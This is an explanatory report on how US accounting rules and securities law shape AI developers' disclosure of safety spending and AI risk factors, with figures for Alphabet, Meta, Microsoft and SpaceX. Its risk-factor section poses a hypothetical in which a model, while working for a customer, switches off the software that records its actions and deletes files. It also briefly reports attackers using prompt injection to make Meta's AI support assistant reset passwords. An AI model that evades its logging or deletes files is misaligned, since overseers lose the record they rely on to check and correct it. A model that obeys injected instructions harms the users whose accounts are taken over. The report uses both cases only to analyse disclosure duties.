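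| Total harm if the incident happens | Expected harm per year | Part that falls on shareholders | Part that falls on others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | None |
| $400 billion | $4 billion | $4 billion | None |
| $4 trillion | $40 billion | $4 billion | $36 billion |
| $40 trillion | $400 billion | $4 billion | $396 billion |

Once the harm reaches $400 billion, the shareholders' expected loss stops rising. An incident 100 times worse is no more material by this measure, although it would be far more important to everyone else. In practice the limit would often apply sooner, because victims may be unable to prove that the developer was responsible.

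Because shareholders' losses are capped, a dangerous decision can benefit them. Suppose that an incident would cause $4 trillion of harm, of which shareholders would bear $400 billion, and that a cut in safety spending saves $5 billion a year but raises the chance of an incident from 1% to 2%. Shareholders' expected loss rises by $4 billion, leaving them with an expected net gain of $1 billion, while the expected loss to other people rises by $36 billion. Investors might well want to know about the cut, but a shareholder interested only in returns would have no reason to object to it.

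Many shareholders hold funds that invest in nearly every listed company, so they would bear some of those wider losses through their other investments. That gives them a financial reason to care about harm beyond the developer, but the argument is difficult to make under the present test. The Court weighed the size of an event against the activity of the company concerned, and Atkins refers to the returns of "the investment", not of a whole portfolio.

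Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), which offered satirical risk factors for the coming AI listings, reported that in September 2026 an Anthropic employee put the odds of human extinction from AI at more than 10%. A 10% chance of losing everything would cost the invented developer's shareholders an expected $40 billion and would be material on almost any reading. But materiality depends on what a reasonable investor needs to know when deciding whether to buy or sell, and selling the shares would not protect anyone from extinction.

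## Why safety spending does not appear as a line in company accounts

US accounting standards do not require companies to break down research spending by purpose, so safety spending need not appear as a separate line. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private body whose rules the SEC recognises, sets the form in which US reporting companies must publish their accounts. Its standards require a research total, a split of costs by type and separate results for a company's main businesses. If they also required a figure for safety spending, companies would have to publish it even if nobody could show that it was material.

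### One total for research

The basic rule dates from 1974 and is now Topic 730 of FASB's Accounting Standards Codification (ASC 730). It covers "activities aimed at developing or significantly improving a product or service", as quoted in the accounting guide *ASC 730 Research and Development*, and similar work on processes. With minor exceptions, a company must deduct these costs from profit in the period when it incurs them and disclose the total for each period. This applies whatever a project's chance of success because, as the textbook chapter *Accounting for Research and Development* explains, the amount spent is often the only thing anyone knows for certain. A developer therefore accounts for failed and successful training runs in the same way.

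Research costs include researchers' pay, materials, contractors' fees and a reasonable share of overheads. If a developer rents computing for research, the rent counts straight away, but if it buys chips that it could later use for something else, it spreads their cost over the years of use, as depreciation. For example, $1 billion of chips bought for research and expected to last five years would add $200 million a year to research costs.

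Some safety work does not count as research. The standard's examples exclude routine testing of products already on sale and trouble-shooting when something breaks. Testing an unreleased model for dangerous abilities would normally count as research, but monitoring it for misuse after launch would usually be a cost of running the service. The cost of lawyers who check that a model complies with safety laws belongs under general and administrative expenses. Safety spending is therefore spread across several lines of the income statement, and even a full breakdown of the research line would miss part of it.

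The SEC can ask for more than FASB requires. According to PwC, SEC staff frequently ask healthcare companies to break down research costs by major product or project. That suits a drug company, whose prospects may depend on two or three medicines in trials. The staff could ask an AI developer to do the same, but a breakdown by model would still combine spending on making each model capable with spending on making it safe.

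### Splitting costs by type

A newer FASB rule, Accounting Standards Update (ASU) 2024-03, will make companies publish more detail about their expenses. It first applies to annual periods beginning after 15 December 2026. Companies that use the calendar year will first follow it in their 2027 annual reports, published early in 2028. Microsoft's financial year starts in July, so its first report under the rule will come later in 2028.

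RSM's *Disaggregation of income statement expenses* (2025) sets out the main requirement, a table in the notes to the accounts. For each relevant expense line, such as research and development, the table shows how much of the expense came from inventory, employee compensation, depreciation and the amortisation of intangible assets (spreading the cost of assets such as patents over time). The company describes any remaining amount in words.

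Take an invented AI developer with $10 billion of research costs. Its table might look like this:

| Type of cost within research | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Employee compensation | $3 billion |
| Depreciation, mostly on the developer's own chips | $1 billion |
| Everything else, mostly rented computing | $6 billion |
| Total | $10 billion |

An investor can see from the table that the developer spends about twice as much on outside costs as on its own researchers, but not how much it spends on safety. Safety researchers' pay is part of the $3 billion, and the computing they use is part of the other two amounts. If the developer moved 500 people from safety research to product development at the same pay, every number in the table would stay the same.

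### Separate results for each business

Large companies also have to report separate results for their main businesses. The segment reporting standard, ASC 280, defines these businesses using the information that the company's top decision-maker, usually the chief executive, uses to run the company. A part of the company is an operating segment if it does business that can bring in revenue, has its own financial information, and has results that the decision-maker regularly reviews. The company generally has to report a segment separately if it makes up at least 10% of revenue, profit or loss, or assets.

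FASB extended the standard in 2023 with ASU 2023-07. Companies must also disclose a segment's significant expenses if the decision-maker regularly receives those figures and they are included in the segment's reported profit. This applies even to companies with only one segment.

This rule could bring a safety figure into the accounts even though it does not mention safety. If the chief executive of a listed AI developer receives a monthly report that shows safety research as a separate cost of the segment, and the amount is significant, the company would have to publish it. The company could avoid this by merging safety with other research before the report reaches the chief executive, but not if the chief executive could easily calculate the amount from other figures in the report. Disclosure therefore depends on how a company reports costs internally, which gives a secretive company a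 reason not to report safety spending separately to its chief executive.

### Alphabet and Google DeepMind

Alphabet's segments are Google Services (which includes search, YouTube and Android), Google Cloud, and Other Bets (ventures such as the robotaxi business Waymo). Alphabet's report for the second quarter of 2026 names its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as the decision-maker and splits the expenses of the two Google segments into employee compensation and everything else (Alphabet, 2026).

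Alphabet reports the central work on Google's AI models outside these segments, under "Alphabet-level activities", which lost $16.8 billion in 2025, up from $10.5 billion in 2024. The loss for the first half of 2026 was $11.2 billion, 75% more than a year earlier. Alphabet attributes these losses primarily to shared AI research, so they are the closest its accounts come to a figure for Google DeepMind.

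These figures are still a poor substitute for a separate line, because the same heading includes philanthropy, shared finance and legal costs, and some fines. It also covers only "certain" shared AI research, so some of Google DeepMind's costs may be in the segments. The segment note does not mention Google DeepMind by name.

The 2025 loss was about 11% of the combined profits of Google Services and Google Cloud, enough to pass the 10% test. But that test applies only to operating segments, and a head office or a department with little revenue of its own is generally not one. The rule on significant expenses also applies only to segments. Even if Pichai received a detailed safety budget for Google's AI models every month, the rule would not require Alphabet to publish it as long as that work stayed outside the segments.

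Alphabet reported research and development expenses of $61.1 billion in 2025, up from $49.3 billion in 2024, and $35.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up 29% on a year earlier. These figures cover the whole group, from search to robotaxis. Alphabet explains the 2025 increase by type of cost, attributing $6.9 billion to employee compensation and $2.4 billion to depreciation. Neither the research totals nor the segment results include a separate figure for safety spending.

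Alphabet singles out items when they help to explain its results. Its annual report identifies a $2.1 billion compensation charge at Waymo, most of it within research. Its third-quarter report is more detailed on other subjects, including the change in the average price of an ad click and $924.4 billion of purchase commitments, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*.

Cybersecurity is a closer comparison, because companies have had to cover it in a separate part of the annual report since 2023. Alphabet's section describes how staff escalate incidents, which board committee oversees the risk and how many years of experience the responsible vice president has. It does not give the cost of any of this, which shows that a company can describe its processes at length in a required section without disclosing what it spends on them.

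### Meta and Microsoft

Meta's AI work is even harder to separate from the rest of the company. Meta reports two segments: Family of Apps, which includes Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and Reality Labs, which makes headsets and smart glasses. It reported a 2025 loss of about $19 billion for Reality Labs but no equivalent figure for Meta Superintelligence Labs, the unit that develops its most advanced models.

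In its 2025 results, Meta forecast capital expenditure of $115 billion to $135 billion for 2026. It linked the increase to both its AI unit and its "core business" but did not say how much would go to each. Company-wide research and development spending was about $57 billion in 2025. Total costs rose 35% to $33.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Meta (2026).

Meta has shown that a large company can produce a figure for what it calls safety. In January 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told the US Senate that the company had spent around $5 billion on safety and security in the previous year. He was testifying about harm to children on social media, and much of the work he meant was finding and removing harmful posts and accounts. That is a different activity from testing models, so the sum is not comparable with an AI laboratory's testing budget. The figure also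 came from testimony, not the audited accounts.

Microsoft reported research and development expenses of $32.5 billion for the year to June 2025. It divides its business into office software and related services, cloud computing, and personal computing, and sells AI products in all three. Its segment results therefore do not show what it spends on developing AI, let alone on making AI safe.

Microsoft reports how its stake in OpenAI affects its profit. For the quarter to June 2026, it reported net income of $35.8 billion, or $35.3 billion without that effect.

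### SpaceX and xAI

SpaceX gives the clearest view of an AI developer inside a larger company, because AI is one of its segments and its prospectus reports the segment's research total, the $5,064 million for 2025 mentioned earlier. The segment lost $6.4 billion that year and another $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*. It also accounted for $7.72 billion of the group's $10.1 billion of capital expenditure in that quarter. Only part of the cost of that equipment will ever count as research, and the cost will be expensed over several years, so the research total is a poor guide to how fast SpaceX is adding computing power now.

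The segment covers much more than xAI's work on Grok. It combines xAI with the social network X, as Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) explains, and had revenue of $818 million in the first quarter. By the third quarter, revenue was $7.6 billion. SpaceX now also rents out computing capacity in xAI's data centres. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites a contract in the prospectus under which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month. A full quarter at that rate is $3.75 billion, about half of the segment's third-quarter revenue.

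Even a published safety figure would be hard to interpret if it combined content moderation with work on the safety of AI models. If SpaceX announced that its AI segment had spent $500 million on safety, most of the money could have gone on removing abusive posts from X. A reader concerned about whether Grok will help someone build a weapon would need the two kinds of spending reported separately.

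SpaceX can report research spending by purpose when it wants to. Its prospectus puts research and development on Starship, the company's largest rocket, at roughly $3 billion for 2025, according to TechRepublic's *Historic SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Starlink, AI, and Mars Ambitions*. Starship spending is easier to separate than AI safety spending because a rocket programme has its own engineers, test sites and hardware, while the people who make Grok safer share computers, data and often job titles with the people who make it more capable.

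| Company | Research total | Closest figure for its AI work | What else that figure includes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabet | $61.1 billion (2025) | Loss of $16.8 billion on Alphabet-level activities (2025) | Philanthropy, shared corporate costs and some fines |
| Meta | About $57 billion (2025) | Results of the Family of Apps segment | Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp |
| Microsoft | $32.5 billion (year to June 2025) | None | Not applicable |
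| SpaceX | $5.1 billion for the AI segment alone (2025) | Results of the AI segment | X and rented-out computing |

None of the amounts in the table separates safety from other work. The first three cover whole companies, so the table doesn't rank AI research budgets either. Anthropic's accounts, covered later, don't include unrelated businesses, but the same accounting standard for research applies to them.

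### One developer, several safety budgets

Suppose the invented developer with $10 billion of research costs decides to publish its safety spending anyway, and assume that it records all the work below as research. It first counts the $200 million it spends on outside testers and researchers who work only on safety, then considers what else to include.

| Work included | Added cost | Running total | Share of research costs |
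| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety researchers and outside testers | $200 million | $200 million | 2% |
| Computing those researchers use | $300 million | $500 million | 5% |
| Security to stop thieves copying the models | $400 million | $900 million | 9% |
| Content moderation and blocking misuse | $300 million | $1.2 billion | 12% |
| Half of the training that makes models both safer and more useful | $1 billion | $2.2 billion | 22% |
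| The other half of that training | $1 billion | $3.2 billion | 32% |

The developer could defend any of these totals, which range from 2% to 32%. In a press release, it could call either figure "our investment in safety" without misstating any cost.

The cost of computing for safety research depends on how a developer divides the bill for shared machines. Suppose it spends $6 billion a year on research computing, and its safety researchers use 5% of the available hours. Their share of the bill is $300 million if the developer divides it by available hours. But if the machines are idle a quarter of the time, the safety researchers account for 6.7% of the hours used, and dividing the bill by hours used raises their share to $400 million. If they run their tests mainly on machines that would otherwise be idle, the developer could also argue that the extra cost is little more than the electricity.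 These choices matter because computing is such a large expense. About half of OpenAI's reported $34 billion of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

A developer might count security as safety spending because a stolen model could end up with people who remove its safeguards. But the developer would protect its most valuable property even if the model were harmless. It could count only the measures that go beyond ordinary commercial protection, though it would then have to decide what ordinary protection is.

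Content moderation includes both safety work, such as blocking requests for help with a weapon, and work that is mostly customer service, such as blocking spam. The same staff and software may do both. Companies also record this work in different parts of their accounts. Alphabet, for example, includes the pay of content reviewers in its cost of revenues, so a figure for safety's share of its research budget would omit that pay.

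Most of the difference between the totals comes from training that serves both safety and commercial purposes, such as teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones. A company could count a project if safety was its main purpose, but then the company's own description of the project determines whether it counts. It could instead count only what it would not have spent for commercial reasons alone. That is closer to what outsiders want to know, but the company has to estimate what it would have done if safety did not matter. Splitting the cost in half avoids both problems but is arbitrary.

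A broad definition can also hide a cut in safety research. Suppose that in the following year the developer halves both its safety research team and the computing that team uses. Spending on dual-purpose training grows by 50% because the models are larger, and nothing else changes. The narrow figure, covering the team and its computing, falls from $500 million to $250 million. The broadest figure rises from $3.2 billion to $3.95 billion, an increase of 23%. Each figure uses the same definition in both years, so keeping the definition fixed does not solve the problem, and readers would need to see the components.

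### What an auditor would need

An auditor cannot decide what safety means on the company's behalf. Accountants can examine figures that no accounting standard defines, but they need written criteria precise enough for different people to reach much the same answer. Before hiring one, the developer would have to settle at least the following:

- It needs a list of the activities that count, including its treatment of security, moderation and legal compliance.
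- It needs a rule for work with more than one purpose, and a named person or committee to apply it.
- It has to put a price on an hour of computing, whether the machine is rented or owned, and decide who bears the cost of idle time.
- Staff who divide their time need timesheets or some other record, and the company has to decide whether their cost includes pay in shares.
- Grants and partners' contributions may or may not reduce the total. Under ASU 2024-03, BDO notes, companies can show reimbursements for shared research either separately or net of the cost.
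- The figure must cover a stated set of businesses and expense lines, and the company must recalculate earlier years whenever it changes the definition.

Alphabet's research pay rose by $6.9 billion in 2025, and $4.2 billion of that increase came from share-based compensation, partly because of Waymo's higher valuation. A developer whose value was rising fast could report a much larger safety budget without hiring anyone or running more tests, because the shares it gave staff would be worth more. Publishing the number of full-time safety staff alongside the cost would let readers notice when this happens.

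Staff time is probably the hardest item to record. On an Alphabet investor call about the company's approach to AI responsibility, one speaker said that "everybody at Google is working on Responsible AI". An auditor could not turn that statement into a cost, because the safety budget would equal the payroll if it covered everybody, and limiting it to specialists would leave out the other employees the speaker meant to include.

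Once the terms are defined, the auditor could test the developer's records. The developer would need to label each large computing job with its purpose when the job starts, since labels added at the end of the year would be easy to adjust. The auditor could then check what a sample of the jobs labelled as safety tests actually did. A job labelled "evaluation", for example, might measure how well the model writes software rather than how safe it is.

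How closely an auditor checks a safety spending figure depends partly on where the company reports it. The auditor examines figures in the notes to the accounts, but only reads those in management's discussion of the results and considers whether they conflict with the accounts. A company can also pay for a separate report on the figure alone. In an annual report, auditors must describe any material matter that required especially difficult judgment, which could well include a safety figure in the notes that counted half the cost of all dual-purpose training.

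Even then, the auditor could confirm only that the training cost $2 billion and that the developer had applied its own rule, not that half was the right share. The $500 million for dedicated researchers and their computing would be much easier to verify. But a developer that published only that amount would appear to spend less on safety if it moved its specialists into the product teams, even if they did the same work.

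## AI risk factors in public companies' filings

Companies' accounts combine safety work with other research, so investors who want to know how a company sees the dangers of its own AI have to read its written disclosures. These are mostly in the risk factors of prospectuses and annual reports. Many more companies have warned about AI since 2022, but they seldom mention anything that has already gone wrong, which can make the warnings misleading.

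### What a risk factor is

Item 105 of Regulation S-K requires a company to discuss the material factors that make an investment in it speculative or risky. Until 2020 the rule covered only the "most significant" factors. Mayer Brown (2021) explains that the SEC amended it partly because the discussions had become long and generic. Companies must now group their risks under headings and put any that could apply to every business at the end. They must also explain concisely how each risk affects them. If the discussion runs past 15 pages, they must add a summary of up to two pages, according to the text on FindLaw. Quarterly reports must cover material changes to the risk factors since the last annual report.

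Unlike a forecast, a risk factor does not have to include an estimate of how likely the event is. An AI developer could warn that a rival may release a better model and that its own model may help someone build a weapon, even if it thinks the first is nearly certain and the second very unlikely. Companies also warn about many things that have never happened to them, so a developer that writes "our models may produce harmful content" has not admitted that they have. Warning that its tests may miss dangerous behaviour also does not commit a developer to more testing.

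### Protection for forecasts

Companies have a duty to write risk factors, and doing so can also help protect them from lawsuits by investors. In 1995 Congress created a safe harbour for forward-looking statements, such as revenue forecasts and plans for new products. Investors cannot win a private lawsuit over such a statement if the company identified it as forward-looking and included meaningful cautions about what could change the outcome. If the cautions are inadequate, investors still have to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false.

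A listed developer might forecast $50 billion of revenue and warn that regulators could order it to withdraw its main model. If they do and revenue falls short, the warning helps protect the company from claims by shareholders who relied on the forecast. A vague sentence about "general business conditions" would offer much less protection, because the cautions must identify important factors that could affect that forecast. Companies therefore have an incentive to be specific about future risks. Eth and Greer (2024), in *The Risk in Disclosing Risk Factors*, observe that public companies include risk factors in nearly every filing and press release.

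The safe harbour does not protect false statements about the past or present, and it does not apply when the SEC brings the case. It also excludes initial public offerings, so SpaceX and Anthropic could not use it for their IPO prospectuses. Courts give some similar protection to forecasts in a prospectus under an older, judge-made doctrine called "bespeaks caution". SpaceX and Anthropic are now reporting companies, so they can use the statutory safe harbour for new forecasts.

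### How many companies warn about AI

Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 companies for words such as "machine learning" and "chatbot". The share that mentioned AI in their risk factors rose from 4% for the 2020 reporting year to 43% for 2024. About a quarter of all companies mentioned AI as a risk but not in the description of their business. Many of these probably use little AI themselves and are worried about competitors, hackers or new laws.

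Large companies report AI risks more often. The Conference Board's *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* (2025) found that 72% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, reported a material AI risk in 2025, up from 12% in 2023. Its update, *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges*, puts the 2025 figure at 83%, compared with the other research group's 43%. Both groups counted annual reports from roughly the same period, so the gap mostly reflects which companies they covered and what they counted as AI. CFO Brew's *72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI risks on 10-Ks* (2025) notes that the Conference Board included robotics and automation.

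Companies' risk factors often mention AI without warning that it may harm anyone. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) studied 328 companies that had provided or used an AI system involved in at least one recorded incident. They used AI models to sort passages from the companies' risk factors by type of harm, and checked samples against a human's judgement. Of the 7,495 passages that mentioned AI, only 2,367 described a recognised type of AI harm. By the third quarter of 2026, 57% of the companies then filing had a current warning about at least one such harm, up from 13% at the end of 2022.

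This increase seems to have had little to do with the companies' own experience. Allmendinger and colleagues counted 972 cases in which a company began disclosing a type of AI harm, and only 6% came within a year of an incident of that type at the same company. Most of the 972 came after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and 27% came in the first three months of 2024. Investors can therefore learn more from a new warning about what lawyers and competitors were discussing at the time than about the safety of the company's products.

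### The risks companies name most and least

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues read 444 sentences from 50 companies to find out what their AI risk warnings covered. Filings spent an average of 11 sentences on legal risks, eight on competition, and five on harms of wider concern to society. A typical legal warning concerned the cost of complying with the EU's AI Act.

*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) looks beyond SEC filings. It covers 539 public documents, including sustainability reports and AI policies, from 200 of the world's largest companies, and compares the risks named in them with the judgements of 272 experts.

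| Study | Named most | Named least |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues (50 US companies) | Legal and competitive risks; among wider harms, misuse such as cyberattacks and fraud | No mention of dangerous capabilities, environmental harm or job losses |
| Allmendinger and colleagues (1,901 incidents) | System failures: filings covered the type of harm in 67% of incidents | Damage to public information, democracy or the distribution of power: 2% |
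| Saeri and colleagues (the 100 largest companies) | Discrimination, 41%; weapons and cyberattacks, 35% | AI acting against its designers' goals, 2%; racing at the expense of safety, 0% |

How severe the experts rated a risk had no clear relationship with how often companies acknowledged it. The study compared only 24 risks, so it could not rule out a modest link in either direction. Of the 13 companies in the top 100 that develop general-purpose AI, 11 acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only two acknowledged that AI might act against human goals. Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX were not publicly listed when the researchers chose their sample, so these findings do not cover them.

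Item 105 explains part of the pattern. Rejected job applicants are more likely to sue a company than people whose news has become less reliable are, so discrimination becomes a financial risk sooner. But Item 105 cannot explain all of it, because Saeri and colleagues found the same omissions in documents where companies were free to discuss harm to other people. Companies may consider the most extreme risks too speculative, or may not want to be associated with them.

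### How much of the text is generic

Nobody has measured what share of AI risk factors is boilerplate, standard wording that would suit almost any company. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found boilerplate common in every group they read but did not count it. Two studies of incidents give partial measures.

Allmendinger and colleagues sampled 94 incidents involving a type of harm that the company had already warned about in its filings, and compared each incident with the warning. In 46 cases, the warning described that harm for the same kind of system or use. In another 43, it was a general sentence about the company's AI, and in five it did not fit the incident. Tesla, whose filings discuss crashes involving its driver-assistance system, accounted for 26 of the 46 specific warnings. Only five of Alphabet's 27 incidents had a specific warning.

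*The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) followed 307 incidents at 21 US-listed companies through the next 12 months of filings. The filings included generic language about AI risk for 278 of the incidents, but that language matched both the technology and the harm for only 84. Companies specifically disclosed four of the incidents, or 1.3%. Allmendinger's group used a larger, overlapping collection and found that companies had themselves reported 1.7% of incidents.

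The few incidents that companies disclosed in some form generally had a financial effect or formal legal consequences. They included incidents that led to losses of about $304 million at the property company Zillow and $478 million at Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi business. Chincholikar and Chawla could not detect any tendency for companies to disclose more severe incidents more often, though they had only seven cases with substantive disclosure.

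These low rates do not show that companies broke the law. The databases consist largely of incidents that reached the news, and many would be immaterial to a company as large as Alphabet. Some also appear in other public records, but an investor who reads only the filings will miss nearly all the incidents. Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, found passages about actual harm in only seven of 9,821 British annual reports, and concluded that this almost certainly reflected where companies report incidents, not how often they happen.

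Warnings can also become less informative as they become more common. Allmendinger's group cites earlier research which found that companies' cybersecurity warnings were associated with later breaches until the SEC issued guidance in 2011. Companies then began to warn about cyberattacks regardless of their exposure, and the association weakened.

### Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta

Alphabet warns in its annual report for 2025 that its AI products "may give rise to risks related to harmful content", inaccuracies, discrimination and several other problems. It adds that AI may harm human rights, privacy or employment, and that this may lead to lawsuits, regulation and damage to its brands. The list of risks has changed slightly each year. Alphabet added rights of publicity in February 2025 and the protection of minors in February 2026.

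The wording of Alphabet's AI risk factor is entirely conditional, even though its models have produced harmful content. In November 2024, its Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Alphabet did not mention this in its next annual report and left the phrase about harmful content unchanged. It is more direct about its hardware, acknowledging in the 2025 report that its devices "have had, and in the future may have, quality issues".

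Alphabet's AI risk factor also contains one of the few references to the cost of making AI safe. Alphabet says it has "already devoted and will continue to invest significant resources" to developing, testing and maintaining its products, partly to limit unintended harm. It used the same words in the reports it filed in January 2024 and February 2025. The sentence gives no amount, so it does not show whether spending on testing rose or fell.

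Microsoft began warning about AI early, cautioning in its 2018 annual report that "AI algorithms may be flawed" and that data might be biased. Microsoft's *Risk Factors* for the year to June 2025 also mentions training methods and covers AI developed by other companies, including OpenAI. Microsoft thus warns the public about OpenAI's models in an SEC filing, but only as a risk to Microsoft itself. The company lists "responsible AI failures" among the events that could damage its brands, but does not identify any that have occurred.

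Meta is more specific about security. In January 2026 it warned that its AI work "may introduce additional risks and vulnerabilities", including errors by AI agents and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the material a model processes. It also listed the theft of model weights, the files that contain a trained model. According to Allmendinger and colleagues, hackers began taking over Instagram accounts on 17 April by getting Meta's AI support assistant to reset passwords. In its quarterly report of 30 April, Meta changed "may introduce" to "have introduced". It thereby acknowledged that the vulnerabilities existed, but did not mention in that passage that anyone had exploited them.

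All three companies describe harm from their models mainly as something that could hurt their own business. Tesla has been franker about its cars, acknowledging in February 2021 that they had been in accidents involving death or injury and that it expected more. This suggests that a listed company can admit serious harm in a risk factor and keep selling the product.

### When "could" becomes misleading

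The half-truth rule applies to risk factors as it does to other statements. If a company knows that an event has already happened but warns of it only as a possibility, investors may believe that it has not. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has applied this reasoning to two large technology companies.

The first case, decided in 2021, concerned the social network Google+. Investors alleged that in early 2018 Google discovered a software flaw that had exposed users' private data to outside developers for about three years. Google fixed the flaw but did not disclose it. An internal memo allegedly warned that disclosure would attract immediate attention from regulators. In its next two quarterly reports, Alphabet told investors that there had been no material changes to its risk factors, which already warned that privacy problems could damage its business.

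The court allowed the investors' claims about those reports to proceed. Alphabet argued that it had already fixed the software, but the court reasoned that the fix did not remove the risk to a business that depends on users' trust. In 2024, Alphabet agreed to pay $350 million to settle the case.

The 2023 decision went further. Facebook had warned in its annual report for 2016 that failing to prevent improper access to users' data could lead to misuse of the data and harm its business. Investors alleged that the company already knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had improperly obtained data on millions of users. The lower court had dismissed the claim because the episode had not yet visibly harmed Facebook. The Ninth Circuit reversed the dismissal, reasoning that the improper access was itself part of the risk Facebook had described as hypothetical, so the investors did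 not have to show that the business had already suffered.

A dissenting judge read the warning as a statement about future harm to the business. On that reading it was accurate, because the harm had not yet occurred. The dissent is somewhat persuasive, since a risk factor is meant to tell investors what might hurt the company. But an investor deciding how seriously to take a warning about misuse would surely want to know that misuse had begun.

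Both decisions came at an early stage, when courts assume that the investors' allegations are true, so neither established that the company had committed fraud. The rule also varies across the country. The Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio and three nearby states, treats risk factors as statements only about the future, not about what has already happened. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the issue.

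The SEC can bring such cases too. Altaba, formerly Yahoo, paid $35 million in 2018 and Facebook paid $100 million in 2019 to settle SEC charges over risks they had described as hypothetical.

### A model that has already evaded its safeguards

A hypothetical California developer warns in its annual report that its models "could evade our safeguards, which could harm our reputation". Two months before the developer filed the report, one of its models, while working for a customer, switched off the software that recorded its actions and deleted some files. The developer fixed the problem within a day and told only the customer.

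Under the Facebook decision, the warning could mislead even if no customer had left, because evading safeguards was part of the risk and had already happened. The quick repair would not settle the matter either, as the Google+ case shows. The developer's best defence would be that the event was immaterial because restoring the files cost little. Investors would reply that the company's sales depend on customers trusting its models to work unsupervised, so one failure of control might matter far more than the repair cost.

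The answer would change with the circumstances:

| What happened before the filing | Is "could" likely to mislead investors? |
| --- | --- |
| Testers told the model to get round a safeguard in a closed experiment, and it succeeded | Probably not, unless the result showed that the safeguards on products already sold did not work |
| The model evaded a safeguard in ordinary use, and the developer published a prominent account | Probably not, because investors could already know |
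| The same, but the developer kept it quiet and the consequences were small | It depends on whether the event was material |
| The same, but several large customers lost data and threatened to leave | Probably yes |

The second row matters because AI developers often publish technical reports on their models' behaviour. A court might accept that a clear public report had corrected the impression the risk factor gave. It would be less likely to accept this if the only mention were a line deep in a long document that few investors read.

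Investors suing under Rule 10b-5 would also have to prove intent or extreme recklessness, which would be hard if the safety team had recorded the event without telling the executives who approved the filing. If the same warning appeared in a prospectus, buyers could sue under section 11 without proving intent.

The developer could avoid most of this danger by writing that its models "have evaded our safeguards and may do so again". If it deleted the warning instead, investors could not sue over pure silence under Rule 10b-5(b), but the SEC could enforce Item 105, and the developer would lose a caution that helps to protect its forecasts. Some lawyers recommend opening the section with a general statement that the company is not indicating whether any of the risks has already occurred. That statement would probably not satisfy the Ninth Circuit if executives knew of a specific and serious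 event.

The same reasoning could apply to safety spending. Suppose the developer warns that competition "could lead us to spend less on safety" after its board has approved a large cut. If the cut is material, the warning is a half-truth, and the developer should disclose that the reduction has begun. It might not have to disclose the size of the budget before or after the cut, as long as what it does say doesn't mislead investors about the scale of the cut.

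## AI washing, and whether claims about safety could count as fraud

Companies can mislead investors by overpraising their AI as well as by playing down its risks. AI washing means making false or exaggerated claims to investors about a company's AI. The name comes from greenwashing, the practice of exaggerating environmental benefits, and Fitzmaurice's *Companies face hefty penalties for product hype* quotes an SEC video that made the same comparison. The SEC, prosecutors and investors all rely on ordinary fraud law, which applies to claims about AI as it does to any others, because AI washing is not a separate offence.

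### Lies, mistakes, praise and promises

Suppose a company sells customer service software and tells investors that its AI resolves 90% of queries without human help. If its managers know that the true rate is 30%, that is AI washing and probably fraud. If they relied on a careful test that turned out to be unrepresentative, the statement is just as false, but it is an honest error, which the anti-fraud Rule 10b-5 does not punish.

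The company might instead call its AI "world-class". Courts call such vague praise puffery and usually dismiss claims based on it, because a reasonable investor would not rely on words that nobody can check. Or the company might promise to reach 90% next year and fall short. A broken promise is fraud only if, when the company made it, it didn't intend to keep it or knew that it couldn't.

Developers' public statements about safety are often praise or promises. A court can't measure a claim like "Safety is at the core of everything we do," but it could check a claim that the safety team used a fifth of the company's computing last year.

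### What the SEC and investors have to prove

| Element of a Rule 10b-5 case | SEC | Private investors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A false statement or half-truth | Must prove | Must prove |
| The fact was material | Must prove | Must prove |
| Intent to deceive, or extreme recklessness | Must prove | Must prove |
| A connection with buying or selling securities | Must prove | Must prove, and must have bought or sold themselves |
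| Reliance on the statement | Need not prove | Must prove |
| A loss that the deception caused | Need not prove | Must prove |

Under a 1995 law, investors who sue for fraud must include specific facts in their complaint that support a strong inference of intent. They usually have to write it without access to the company's internal documents, but the SEC can demand documents and testimony before it decides whether to sue.

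Investors can prove reliance much more easily when a company's shares are listed. In *Basic v. Levinson*, the Supreme Court let investors presume that the market price reflects a company's public statements, even false ones, so buyers need not show that they read them. Private companies' shares don't trade on such a market, so each investor has to show that they knew about the statement and acted on it.

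The SEC can also use section 17(a)(2) of the 1933 Act, which applies when someone obtains money or property through a false statement while selling securities. The agency needs to prove only negligence, a lack of reasonable care. Most courts do not let investors sue under that section.

All of these rules also apply to private developers. The fraud provision of the 1934 Act covers securities registered on an exchange "or any security not so registered", so a private developer breaks the law if it deceives the funds that buy its shares.

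### The SEC's main cases

| Company | What it claimed | What the SEC found or alleged | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delphia (2024) | Its AI predicted which companies would do well | It did not have that capability | Settled; $225,000 penalty |
| Global Predictions (2024) | It was the first regulated AI financial adviser | The claim was false | Settled; $175,000 penalty |
| Joonko (2024) | It had more than 100 customers and over $1 million of revenue | The founder invented customers and revenue while raising at least $21 million | SEC lawsuit and criminal charges |
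| Presto Automation (2025) | Its AI took drive-through orders without human staff | Most orders needed human help | Settled; no penalty |
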